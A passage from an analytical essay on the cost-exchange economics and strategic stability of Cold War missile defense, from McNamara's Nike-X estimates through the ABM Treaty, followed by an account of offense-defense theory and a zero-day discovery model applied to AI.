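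McNamara also thought the costs in the table were too low, since past experience suggested they would really be 50 to 100 percent higher. He expected that once the Army started building, people in less protected places such as Tampa and Sacramento would ask why they were paying taxes to defend New York. With such pressures, he thought a defense against the Soviet Union would cost about $40 billion over ten years.

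McNamara concluded that Nike-X would not reduce the damage from a Soviet attack "in any meaningful sense". His own table does not quite support this for Posture B. Even after the Soviet response, 25 million fewer Americans would die if the Soviets struck first. Part of that benefit would come from other programs, because both postures assumed better bomber defenses and $800 million of extra fallout shelters, and he did not separate their effects. The estimates also assumed that Nike-X would work about as well as its designers hoped, and they did not count deaths from firestorms, disease or the collapse of ordinary life.

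### How many deaths were acceptable?

McNamara also worked out what it would cost the Soviets to offset an American defense. The cost depended on how many Americans they thought they needed to be able to kill to deter the United States.

| American deaths the Soviets consider enough (millions) | American dollars spent for each Soviet dollar |
|---|---|
| 22 | 4.00 |
| 33 | 2.00 |
| 44 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.80 |
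| 66 | 0.60 |

The Soviets could restore their ability to kill 22 million people for a quarter of what the United States had spent to remove it, but restoring their ability to kill 66 million would cost them more than the United States had spent on the defense.

In McNamara's table, attack and defense cost the same at 44 million American deaths. The table's steps of 11 million suggest a population of about 220 million, so 80 percent would survive. The 1964 estimates of this break-even point were between 70 and 80 percent survival in the September study, for a typical mix of Soviet forces, and between about 55 and 65 percent in Kent's original study. Even on the estimate most favorable to defense, attacking became cheaper once the United States wanted to keep deaths below about a fifth of its population.

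The estimates differ partly because they include different weapons. McNamara's may understate the Soviet advantage because he based the cost of the Soviet response on mobile missiles, which the analysts of September 1964 had found a worse buy for the Soviets than a larger number of well-chosen missiles in silos. Those analysts also priced Soviet weapons as if American companies had built them, so their ratios don't measure how much either program would have strained its country's economy. This matters because a rich defender can afford a ratio of 1.5 against a poor attacker.

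McNamara's case against defending cities did not depend on attack being cheaper than defense, because he was virtually certain that the Soviets would pay whatever it took to keep their deterrent. They had already shown that they did not base such decisions on cost alone. For more than a decade they had spent much more than the United States on defenses against bombers, although the Strategic Air Command expected about 85 percent of its bombers to get through.

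### How much depended on decoys

The September study has enough detail to redo the simple calculation with realistic numbers. It put the cost of Nike-X at $2.4 billion plus $2 million for each object shot down. Against a defended city, one type of Soviet missile would carry five warheads and 22 decoys that radar crews could not tell from warheads. Stopping all 27 objects would add $54 million to the cost of the defense. By the study's cost formula, the missile cost about $22 million, so the ratio of added defense cost to missile cost was about 2.5, the same as in the invented example.

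If the crew could recognize every decoy, it would need to stop only the five warheads. That would cost $10 million, and the ratio would fall below 0.5. Whether defense was cheaper than attack therefore depended on telling warheads from decoys, which was the least certain part of the technology.

Better discrimination might not have helped for long, however, because the Soviets could have replaced the decoys with real warheads. The missile could carry about 4,000 pounds, and the study's American warheads for attacking defended cities weighed 200 pounds each. If Soviet engineers matched that weight, one missile could carry 20 warheads. Stopping all 20 would cost $40 million, for a ratio of about 1.8.

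The analysts made this calculation for an American attack on a Soviet defense, and they left out decoys because decoys might not work. A thousand pounds of payload on new Polaris missiles cost about $7 million and carried five small warheads. The Soviets would have to spend $10 million on a copy of Nike-X to stop those warheads, so the defense would cost about 1.4 times as much as the attack.

### Small arsenals

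McNamara recommended against defending cities from the Soviet Union. He did recommend a light version of Nike-X, costing about $4 billion, to guard against a Chinese attack, an accidental launch, and threats to fire one or a few missiles. He expected 25 Chinese missiles to kill 5 million Americans without a defense and none with it. For 75 missiles, the figures were 10 million and 1 million.

The defense had an advantage against China because China could not build many missiles soon, not because the cost ratio was better. The part of the system that would protect the country from China cost about $3.5 billion, or $47 million for each of the 75 missiles. That was more than twice the $20 million that Kent had assumed for a Soviet missile, but the United States could afford it for a few dozen missiles. McNamara doubted that China would have a significant number of ICBMs before the mid-1970s,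 and he thought that fairly modest additions to the defense would hold the damage down well beyond 1985.

### Guarding only some silos

The light system would also protect part of the Minuteman force, for an extra $660 million. In the worst case McNamara considered, accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each would leave only 90 Minutemen by 1974. With the defense, 280 would survive. Each missile saved would cost about $3.5 million counting only the extra money, or $21 million counting the whole light system. Kent had priced a reliable Minuteman at $12 million over five years, so defending the silos was a good buy only if the United States was going to build the rest of the system anyway. McNamara thought the Soviets could reduce the number of surviving missiles by 90 if they attacked the radars first.

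A defender of silos, unlike a defender of cities, can secretly give up some of its targets to save the others. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos, and any warhead that gets through destroys its silo. The defender has 100 interceptors that never miss. If it uses one interceptor at each silo, one warhead still gets through at every silo, and all 100 are destroyed. If it uses two at each of 50 silos and abandons the rest, 50 survive.

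The attacker could destroy those 50 by sending a third warhead to each, but it doesn't know which silos they are, so it must add 100 warheads. The defender needs only 50 more interceptors to stop the ones aimed at those 50 silos. At the prices of the first example, with one warhead on each missile, the attacker pays $1 billion and the defender $150 million, a ratio of 0.15. Guarding all the silos would double the ratio to 0.3. This tactic works only if the interceptors can cover several silos or the attacker can't find out which ones they cover.

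A defender of missile silos chooses which ones to protect after the attacker has committed its missiles. In the defense of cities, the defender places its interceptors first, and the attacker then chooses its targets. Kent's defender also guarded only some places, but the attacker could see which ones and avoided them. Missiles in silos are interchangeable, so losing half of them may be acceptable, but a government could hardly plan to abandon half its cities.

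### Nitze's test

The question came back in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived hopes of stopping a large missile attack. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the administration, proposed two conditions for deploying missile defenses. They had to be able to survive an attack on themselves, and they had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding to the defense must be cheap enough that the other side has no incentive to add missiles to overcome it.

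Nitze's second condition concerns only additional spending, so it corresponds to the incremental ratio in Kent's table, not the total. One ratio can favor the defense while the other favors the offense. With three Soviet missiles at each site, the United States could offset each additional dollar of Soviet spending for about 90 cents even at the highest survival level, which meets Nitze's condition. But it would first have to spend more than three times as much as the Soviets to reach that level.

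With one missile at each site, the incremental ratio was between one and three, and the same American program failed the test. The Soviets could choose whether to put one missile or three at each site. *Damage Limiting* listed several other ways they could raise American costs, including spreading their missiles out, building smaller ones and putting more of them in submarines.

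## Did defending cities make war more likely?

Even a country rich enough to defend its cities at any price would have had to consider how its rival would respond. Critics of missile defense in the 1960s argued that defending cities speeds up an arms race and that it tempts a government to strike first in a crisis. People often confuse these two claims, but either can be true without the other. Two countries may build up missiles for decades without wanting to fire them, and a government may panic in a crisis and use the weapons it already has.

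Defending cities could feed an arms race because each side plans around the other's weapons. If the United States built a defense that would stop half of the warheads the Soviet Union could fire in retaliation, Soviet planners who wanted to keep the same power to retaliate would need twice as many surviving warheads. American planners would see the new missiles, be unable to tell whether they were for retaliation or for an attack on Minuteman silos, and order more missiles and interceptors of their own. These weapons take years to build, so each side must start before it knows how well the other's defense will work, and cautious planners assume that it will work well. The Soviet response is the doubtful step, because it requires planners who insist on being able to do a certain amount of damage and a government that will pay for it.

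The temptation to strike first comes from the forces countries already have. Suppose two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, a surprise attack destroys half of the victim's missiles, and 400 warheads are enough to ruin a society, as McNamara estimated. Without defenses, a country that strikes first receives 500 warheads in reply, and a country that waits may receive 1,000. Either number would ruin it, so it has no reason to hurry. Now suppose one country has 400 interceptors that never miss. If it strikes first, 100 of the 500 warheads fired in reply get through. If it waits and the enemy fires all 1,000 at its cities, 600 get through. Striking first would now save it from ruin, though the damage would still be terrible. The enemy can work this out too, so it has a reason to fire before it loses its missiles, even if it has no defense of its own.

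Submarines weaken the temptation to strike first, because a first strike can't destroy missiles hidden at sea. In the mid-1960s the United States had far more of these missiles than the Soviet Union, so Soviet planners had more reason than American planners to fear an enemy that could both strike first and defend its cities.

McNamara's 1966 estimates fit the example only in part. Without Nike-X, striking first would have saved 20 million American lives. With Posture A, the lighter version of Nike-X, the same number of Americans would have died whoever struck first, provided the Soviets did not respond to the deployment. But American deaths in a war the United States started would have fallen from 80 million to 15 million. By these estimates, the Soviets had more reason to fear that an American president would no longer be deterred than that he would panic. McNamara warned that small changes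 in the attack could change such estimates greatly. The Pentagon's 1964 summary study, which included a large counterforce program, came closer to the example, since about 50 million more Americans would have died if the Soviets fired first.

### The meeting in Austin

On December 6, 1966, President Johnson met McNamara, Deputy Secretary Cyrus Vance and the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Austin, Texas, to review the defense budget. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966) record that they disagreed on only five major issues, including missile defense.

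General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for deployment. The Soviets were building a defense around Moscow and adding ICBMs in hardened silos at a faster rate, and he said that together these programs could weaken American retaliation. He wanted to defend 25 cities for $10 billion over ten years, and thought this might save 30 to 50 million lives. He doubted that anyone could predict the Soviet response, but said it would at least divert Soviet money, and that missiles with several warheads would have to carry less explosive power. He also said that deterrence depended on state of mind as well as technology, and that a defense would strengthen it whatever the Soviets did.

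Johnson asked whether the country would be better off if the Soviets did not respond to an American defense. McNamara agreed that it would, but called a lack of Soviet response "inconceivable". He considered a war that the United States started, because that was the war Soviet forces had to deter. The official text leaves out some of his figures, which appear in another transcription, *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966). By his figures, if the United States had a $10 billion defense and the Soviets had not responded to it, such a war would kill 70 million Soviet citizens and 15 million Americans.

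McNamara thought the Soviets would have to add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand both its defense and its offensive forces. He expected two decades of this buildup to cost each country $31 to $40 billion and leave neither better off.

General Harold Johnson of the Army objected that there were limits to what the Soviets could do. McNamara cited an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate, both of which indicated that the Soviets would have to react. This was a forecast, because the United States had never deployed a missile defense for them to react to.

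The evidence that the United States reacted to Soviet defenses was better. General John McConnell of the Air Force said these defenses had forced the United States to spend heavily to make sure its weapons got through. McNamara answered that the United States had overreacted and had done more than enough to keep its ability to retaliate. Vance said the government had gone ahead with Poseidon, a new submarine missile that would carry many warheads, because it needed to keep that ability.

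Wheeler also said that a defense would show that the United States was not planning to strike first. But his statements as a whole would not have reassured a Soviet planner. He wanted to preserve American nuclear superiority, which he believed had helped in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and he counted a reduced American first-strike capability among the harms of the Soviet programs.

The president kept asking for a middle ground. McNamara offered the light version of Nike-X from his memorandum and suggested using it to explore a freeze with the Soviets. Vance and McNamara both expected cities left out of the Joint Chiefs' plan to demand protection too, which would turn it into a $20 billion program.

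### A balance of uncertainty

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advised the Pentagon, had reached the opposite conclusion that September. Its chairman, Richard Latter of RAND, argued in the board's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) that the Soviet defense had already upset deterrence. American planners could no longer be sure that their missiles would reach Soviet cities, while Soviet planners could be sure of reaching undefended American ones. In a confrontation, this might leave the United States unable to act firmly. An American defense would make the Soviets uncertain too, and Latter thought this "balance of uncertainty" would maintain deterrence as long as American forces still had a good chance of inflicting unacceptable damage.

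Earlier plans had tried to meet the most sophisticated attack the Soviets might ever launch, so they took years and gave the Soviets time to prepare decoys. The task force proposed instead to quickly build a fairly simple system with 1,500 interceptors, which engineers could improve as Soviet missiles improved. As far as the task force knew, Soviet missiles of the day carried single warheads without decoys, and this system could handle them. It would cost about $6 billion, including five years of operation.

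| Reliable Soviet missiles | American deaths with no interceptors (millions) | With 1,000 interceptors | With 2,000 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 55–60 | 15–20 | 10–15 |
| 500 | 75–125 | 25–40 | 20–25 |
| 1,000 | 100–145 | 50–85 | 35–50 |

These estimates assume that the defense works ideally and that each interceptor destroys one missile. The task force also admitted that the defense might stay effective against the Soviets indefinitely only at great cost. It recommended continually reviewing Soviet progress and deciding in each budget whether to continue the competition.

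The task force and McNamara therefore agreed more than their conclusions suggest, since both expected the Soviets to respond. The task force thought the United States could stay ahead long enough to be useful, and that even in an arms race, deterrence would be stronger than it was with American cities undefended. It did not examine whether the Soviets would accept uncertainty any more calmly than the Americans had. The United States was already speeding up work on penetration aids and new missiles to regain its own certainty, so there was little reason to expect the Soviets to do less.

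### Kosygin and Brennan

Soviet leaders at first rejected the idea that a defense could be dangerous. In London in February 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin said that antimissile weapons were meant to save lives, not kill people, and did not cause the arms race. Johnson and McNamara tried to change his mind that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) says that McNamara explained to "a bemused Kosygin" at lunch why missile defenses were destabilizing.

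Kosygin's view is intuitive, since an interceptor over Moscow threatens only those attacking Moscow. McNamara answered that it also stops retaliation, and that a country that no longer fears retaliation is more dangerous to its neighbors. But he applied this argument to the Soviets with little urgency, because he thought their defenses worked badly.

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, objected on moral grounds to leaving cities exposed. He held that a government's first duty is to protect its people, and that it was perverse to deliberately keep them as hostages so that an enemy would feel secure. Brennan is usually credited with the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, which he meant as a criticism. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union limit offensive missiles and allow defenses.

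McNamara believed that the United States could not protect its cities because the Soviets could always make them vulnerable again, and nobody has a duty to attempt the impossible. Brennan could reply that the Soviets could do this only because they were free to build more missiles, and that an agreement might change that. The example of the two countries with 400 interceptors shows what his proposal would have involved. In each row below, a surprise attack again destroys half of the victim's missiles.

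| Missiles on each side | Warheads that hit a country if it strikes first | Warheads that hit it if the enemy strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 600 |
| 500 | 0 | 100 |

With 2,000 missiles on each side, 400 interceptors make little difference, because the country is ruined whether or not it strikes first. With 500 missiles, it survives whether or not it strikes first, which is Brennan's goal. With 1,000, it survives only if it strikes first, and countries that reduce their arsenals gradually have to pass through this stage. The danger at this stage comes from the combination of defended cities and vulnerable missiles. If a surprise attack destroyed only a tenth of the missiles, the numbers in the middle row would be 500 and 600, and striking first would no longer save either country.

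### The speech of September 1967

McNamara made his case in public on September 18, 1967, before newspaper editors in San Francisco. He said that whatever the United States and the Soviet Union intended, a buildup by one necessarily triggered a reaction by the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fueled the arms race. He argued that it applied to defensive as well as offensive weapons, and even to steps a country had not taken but realistically might. If the United States built a heavy defense, he said, the Soviets would add enough warheads to cancel it.

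McNamara then announced that the United States would build a "thin" missile defense against China for about $5 billion. Yet nearly three-quarters of the speech was about the Soviet Union, according to Gwertzman (1967) in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*. McNamara rejected a heavy $40 billion shield, predicted strong pressure to expand the thin system into one, and asked the country to resist that pressure. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon calls the speech "deeply conflicted" in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

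McNamara had private doubts about the official reason for the system. Rostow (1967) reported in August, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, that McNamara had reservations about the dates given for a Chinese ICBM. China did not deploy one that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s. The Joint Chiefs and much of Congress wanted a defense, and a small one aimed at China gave them something without directly challenging the Soviets. It might also be useful in negotiations. A RAND analyst quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* compared the decision to acquiring a card the United States had been missing.

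Gwertzman reported that Congress reacted favorably on the whole, though some members criticized the delay. Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, hoped it was not too late. But Senator William Fulbright called the decision a failure of diplomacy and predicted that the thin system would soon become a thick one.

### From Sentinel to the treaty

McNamara named the system Sentinel at a news conference that November (transcript, LBJ Presidential Library, 2025). Sentinel ran into trouble when the Army began choosing sites near large cities. According to a congressional speech from January 1969, *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, the Army wanted to put nuclear-armed Spartans in a suburb about 25 miles from Chicago. An Army colonel conceded at a hearing that a base in Wisconsin, about 125 miles north of the city, would protect Chicago just as well against a primitive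 Chinese attack.

The Defense Science Board's report may explain why the closer site was wanted. The task force had recommended putting interceptors near the largest populations so that they could later form part of a short-range defense of the cities, which would have been the expansion McNamara had warned against. Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's former vice president, came out against Sentinel in February 1969. He thought it was likely to disrupt the nuclear balance, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969).

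President Nixon replaced Sentinel in March 1969 with Safeguard, which used much the same radars and interceptors but put them first around Minuteman silos. This moved the sites away from suburbs where residents were angry about them. It also answered part of the strategic objection, because protecting American missiles did not reduce the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against cities. Soviet planners still had reason to worry, because large radars built to defend silos could later help defend cities. The Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard that August.

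Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles, but allowed two defended sites, one around the capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, and it required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward. Negotiators cared about radars because they took years to build and were easy to photograph from space, so each side could detect early if the other was preparing a forbidden defense. American officials later accused the Soviets of violating the rule on radar placement by building one deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted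 the violation in 1989.

The Soviets kept their site at Moscow. The Americans chose the Minuteman field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where Safeguard became fully operational in October 1975. The House voted to close Safeguard the next day, and the Army shut most of it down within months.

Soviet leaders may have signed because they had come to accept McNamara's argument or because they feared losing a race in radars and computers to the United States, and their signature alone is not enough to tell which.

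### American warheads against Moscow's interceptors

American planning in the 1960s is the best evidence for the action-reaction argument. In late 1966 the Soviets were building six Galosh complexes around Moscow, and McNamara expected 96 launchers by about 1970. To the northwest they were also building the Tallinn system, which some American analysts took for a missile defense. The Joint Chiefs cited Tallinn as a reason to build Nike-X. According to an Office of the Historian summary, later intelligence showed that the Tallinn system was weak and no major threat to American retaliation.

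American planners prepared for a large Soviet missile defense before they knew whether the Soviets would build one. They projected between 800 and 4,750 Soviet interceptors for 1976. They also considered a worse case, beyond the intelligence estimates, in which the Soviets added 1,000 a year and had 7,200 by 1974. McNamara told Johnson that the government had proposed Minuteman III, with three independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), and a faster schedule for Poseidon as a hedge against this kind of threat. The proposals were also a hedge against the Soviets putting MIRVs on their own large missiles.

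The United States planned to have 1,683 missiles in 1976, slightly fewer than in 1967, but they would carry 6,931 warheads, about four each. The Soviets stopped at 64 launchers around Moscow. Most of the defense the United States had reacted to was never built, which fits McNamara's claim that countries respond to what a rival might build.

Britain also reacted, at greater relative cost. Its few Polaris submarines existed largely to threaten Moscow, and Galosh might have stopped their missiles. In the 1970s British engineers developed Chevaline, a modified Polaris missile that carried two warheads instead of three to make room for decoys. It cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982.

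But fear of Soviet defenses was only one reason the United States began building MIRVs. The services also wanted them because putting several warheads on one missile was a cheap way to cover more targets, including Soviet silos. The 1972 treaty limited Soviet interceptors and removed most of the fear of Soviet defenses, yet the United States went on installing MIRVs through the decade. An accompanying agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on them.

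McNamara's own habits also contributed. In a conversation with President Kennedy in December 1962, which Krepon quotes, he recommended buying twice the estimated requirement for strategic forces, a rule that leads a planner to buy many weapons against even a modest threat.

### Did the Soviets react to American defenses?

The evidence for a Soviet reaction is weaker. Wohlstetter attacked the arms-race thesis in a series of articles that began in 1974, and dismissed action-reaction as a "portentous tautology". He compared American forecasts of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s with later Soviet deployments, and found that after the early exaggerations the forecasts were usually too low. Inflation-adjusted American spending on strategic forces had also been falling for years. If the United States was racing because it overestimated its rival, its forecasts should have been too high and its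 spending should have risen.

The forecast in McNamara's 1966 memorandum fits this criticism. It projected that the Soviets would have 800 to 1,100 ICBMs by mid-1971, but the 1972 agreement froze them at about 1,600 launchers, including those under construction. In the meantime, the number of American ICBMs had not grown, and the United States had no working missile defense. The Soviets were therefore not responding to American interceptors, though they may have been catching up with the American buildup of the early 1960s.

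Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, takes the criticism further in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021). He argues that the 1972 treaty tested whether American restraint would bring Soviet restraint, and that it did not. Supporters had told the Senate that without American defenses the Soviets would stop adding ICBMs. Instead, the number of warheads on Soviet missiles more than tripled in the decade after the treaty. Payne cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control, who said the treaty freed resources for the next generation of ICBMs with MIRVs. Payne's colleague David Trachtenberg quotes a 1972 RAND study by Andrew Marshall, who found no well-documented, rapid cycle of action and reaction.

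This shows that Soviet planners did not need an American defense as a reason to build missiles. It is weak evidence of how they would have responded to American restraint, however, because the United States was installing thousands of new warheads in the same years. Much of the institute's criticism is also aimed at the claim that American programs were the main cause of the arms race, which is stronger than McNamara's claim that each country influenced the other. Trachtenberg himself accepts that the two countries' programs interacted.

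The Soviet buildup also doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had defended its cities heavily. The Soviets might have built even more. They never had to decide whether to, because neither country deployed a defense that could protect its cities from the other's main force. For the same reason, no Cold War crisis tested whether such a defense would tempt anyone to strike first.

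### After the United States left the treaty

The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, mainly to build a defense against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea. It eventually deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Trachtenberg points out that Russia signed a treaty for deep cuts in strategic warheads only weeks before the withdrawal took effect. Both countries later agreed to cut their deployed warheads to 1,550 each by 2018.

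If the action-reaction argument implies that Russia should have added warheads, it was wrong in this case, because Russia's force shrank. But the force would probably have shrunk anyway, since Russia was short of money and had many aging missiles. The 44 US interceptors could also do little against 1,550 Russian warheads.

Russia did respond in other ways. The day after the American withdrawal, it renounced an earlier agreement that would have banned ICBMs with several warheads. In 2018 President Putin presented a maneuvering glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described them as answers to American missile defense. Cimbala and Lowther report in *Strategic Missile Defense and Nuclear Arms Control* that Russian leaders have also threatened to make other arms control agreements depend on settling the dispute over missile defense.

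China had more reason to worry. In 2002 it had about 20 ICBMs that could reach most of the United States. If a surprise attack destroyed all but five of them, 44 American interceptors would be more than enough for the rest, since they could engage 11 warheads even with four fired at each. Yet China expanded slowly at first. It put more missiles on trucks and submarines, which made them harder to destroy, and added multiple warheads to some of its older missiles.

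China's nuclear arsenal began to grow rapidly only much later. In 2021, researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs, four years before the United States announced Golden Dome, its plan for a much larger defense. By 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, about three times its estimate for 2020. Chinese officials have long objected to American missile defense, but accurate American conventional weapons, the dispute over Taiwan and a wish for great-power status could also explain the buildup. The delay of almost twenty years also makes it hard to attribute the growth mainly to the withdrawal from the treaty.

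## Can offense-defense theory be applied to AI?

In the 1970s, some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities but accepted them around missile silos. In 1978, Robert Jervis explained this preference with a general theory of what makes the security dilemma mild or severe. He also applied the theory to forts, railroads and battleships. Writers on AI now use it too, though some of its assumptions fit missiles better than software.

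### Two variables and four situations

Jervis asked whether offense or defense has the advantage, and whether countries need different weapons to attack than to defend.

Jervis defines offense as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy another country's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This definition covers cost, which is the cost-exchange ratio applied to any kind of force. It also covers timing, which is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both countries already have.

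Cost mainly affects arms races. Suppose country A spends $100 million on new forces, country B offsets them for $50 million, and A offsets B's response for $25 million. If the cost of each response keeps halving, the two countries together never spend more than $200 million. If each response instead costs one and a half times the one before, spending grows without limit. Timing mainly affects crises, as with Wohlstetter's gunfighters.

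When countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can judge a neighbor's intentions by what it buys. A country that relies on forts, for example, is visibly not preparing a conquest. Peaceful countries can recognize one another, get warning when a neighbor starts buying weapons for attack, and agree to ban those weapons. Jervis conceded that many weapons serve both purposes. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its advancing army when it attacked Israel in 1973.

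The two variables produce four situations, and Jervis gave a nuclear example of each.

| Which side has the advantage | Do attack and defense need different weapons? | What Jervis expected | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense | No | Peaceful countries behave like aggressors, and crises lead to war | Both sides rely on missiles that a first strike can destroy |
| Defense | No | A buildup worries the neighbors, but less than it helps the builder | Both sides rely on well-protected ICBMs with one warhead each |
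| Offense | Yes | Peaceful countries can show their intentions, but aggression can succeed | Both sides rely on submarines that the enemy can find |
| Defense | Yes | Countries can be safe without threatening one another | Both sides rely on submarines that the enemy can't find |

Europe before 1914 came close to the first row. Its leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, so they hurried to mobilize. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns strongly favored the defender. Jervis thought Europe would have been in the safest situation if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. His theory therefore depends on leaders' beliefs about the balance as well as the balance itself.

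A shift toward offense may not always make countries worse off, according to a later mathematical model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two countries choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, since a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large armies and any war is a big one. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. That last result is not reassuring for nuclear war, because even a short one can kill most of the population.

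### Why protecting cities counted as offensive

Jervis treated nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defense, although they seem to belong in the first row of the table because nobody in 1978 could defend a city against a large nuclear attack. He reasoned that the threat of retaliation protected a country about as well as a strong defense would have. Both superpowers could have a second-strike capability at the same time, and neither gained by attacking first. Deterring a direct attack was also fairly cheap for the United States, at less than 1 percent of its national product by his estimate.

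When safety depends on the threat of retaliation, protecting cities can count as offensive. McNamara had argued that a country that could save its people from retaliation would be free to attack, so Jervis classed city defenses, civil defense and highly accurate warheads as mainly offensive. He classed hardened silos and warning systems as purely defensive because they didn't make a first strike easier.

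Land-based missiles were both offensive and defensive, because they could destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos or retaliate against cities. Each side therefore had to watch how many the other built. Submarine missiles were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and they were of little use for finding enemy submarines. Jervis argued that if both sides relied on submarine missiles, each could decide how many to build regardless of how many the other had.

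A country needed antisubmarine forces to attack those submarines. A peaceful country could in principle do without such forces, but the US Navy also wanted them to protect shipping in a European war. And a navy had to research ways of finding submarines before it could be confident that its own were safe.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

The political scientist Jack Levy objected in 1984 that writers used "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including the ease of taking territory, the cost of overcoming a defender, and the benefit of striking first. The same situation can favor offense by one of these measures and defense by another. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union could have overwhelmed a heavy defense of American cities for less than the defense would have cost, which favored offense. But it would have gained nothing by striking first while American submarines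 could still retaliate.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann answered with a narrower definition of the balance, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3. They treat the benefit of striking first as a separate concept.

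Their measure applies to a particular attacker, defender and goal. Germany in 1940 could defeat the French army on land but could not get its own army across the English Channel, so it faced one balance against France and another against Britain. Measuring the balance this way answers much of Levy's objection, but it means giving up the idea that a technology favors offense or defense everywhere. Someone who asks whether AI favors the attacker would have to say who is attacking whom, and for what purpose.

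In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railroads, improvements in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that a technology can occasionally favor offense or defense, but that leaders' perceptions of this balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If he is right, even a perfect measurement of the balance would be a poor guide to whether war is coming.

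Offense-defense theory could still be a good guide to what governments should buy. Jervis thought that a better understanding of first-strike incentives was one reason the superpowers replaced their vulnerable bombers and missiles. Beliefs about the offense-defense balance may therefore change what a country builds, even if they seldom determine whether it goes to war.

Jervis's other variable is also in doubt. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that offensive realists, who expect states to keep seeking power over one another, see little hope of inferring a country's intentions from its choice of forces. An aggressor also has reasons to look peaceful.

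### What changes when both sides spend more

Definitions like Glaser and Kaufmann's leave open whether the balance stays the same as budgets grow. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) addresses this question with the example of a defender building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling the spending to complete the wall far more than doubles its value.

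They apply the idea to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, and let A and D be the number that the attacker and the defender each find by searching independently. The defender has missed any particular flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so the number of flaws that only the attacker knows is on average

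S = A × (N − D) / N

In the table below, the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. One unit of effort finds one flaw.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Effort an attacker would need to expect one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

When both sides double their effort from 25 to 50, the attacker gains about six zero-days. When they double it again, the attacker has none left. The last column shows why a single ratio can mislead. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs only 4 percent of the defender's effort if the defender has found 50 flaws, but slightly more than the defender's effort if the defender has found 99.

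This may settle an older disagreement about whether defenders should search for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker has probably not found the same flaws as the defender, so fixing them achieves little. In the model, he is right when both sides have found few flaws. If each has found 10 out of 100, they have only one in common on average, but if each has found 90, they have 81 in common.

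The model simplifies in ways that matter for AI. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but if both use similar AI tools they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. It also assumes that programmers add no new flaws, but a defender who finds 90 flaws a year in software that gains 100 will never catch up. Finally, it assumes a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, although users may take months to install the fix.

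Garfinkel and Dafoe describe four conditions that together are enough for rising investment to help the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender must win at any point it has fully covered, and with enough money it must be able to cover every point. Until the defender has invested that much, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps in its coverage. Finally, an attack must fail as a whole if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at even one.

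A ground invasion probably meets these conditions. The usual rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the place where it tries to break through. An attacker can reach that ratio against a thin line by concentrating its forces, but not against a line already packed with troops. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian frontier, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

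Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because a defender can't fill the sky with interceptors without their getting in one another's way. The expected number of hits on the target is

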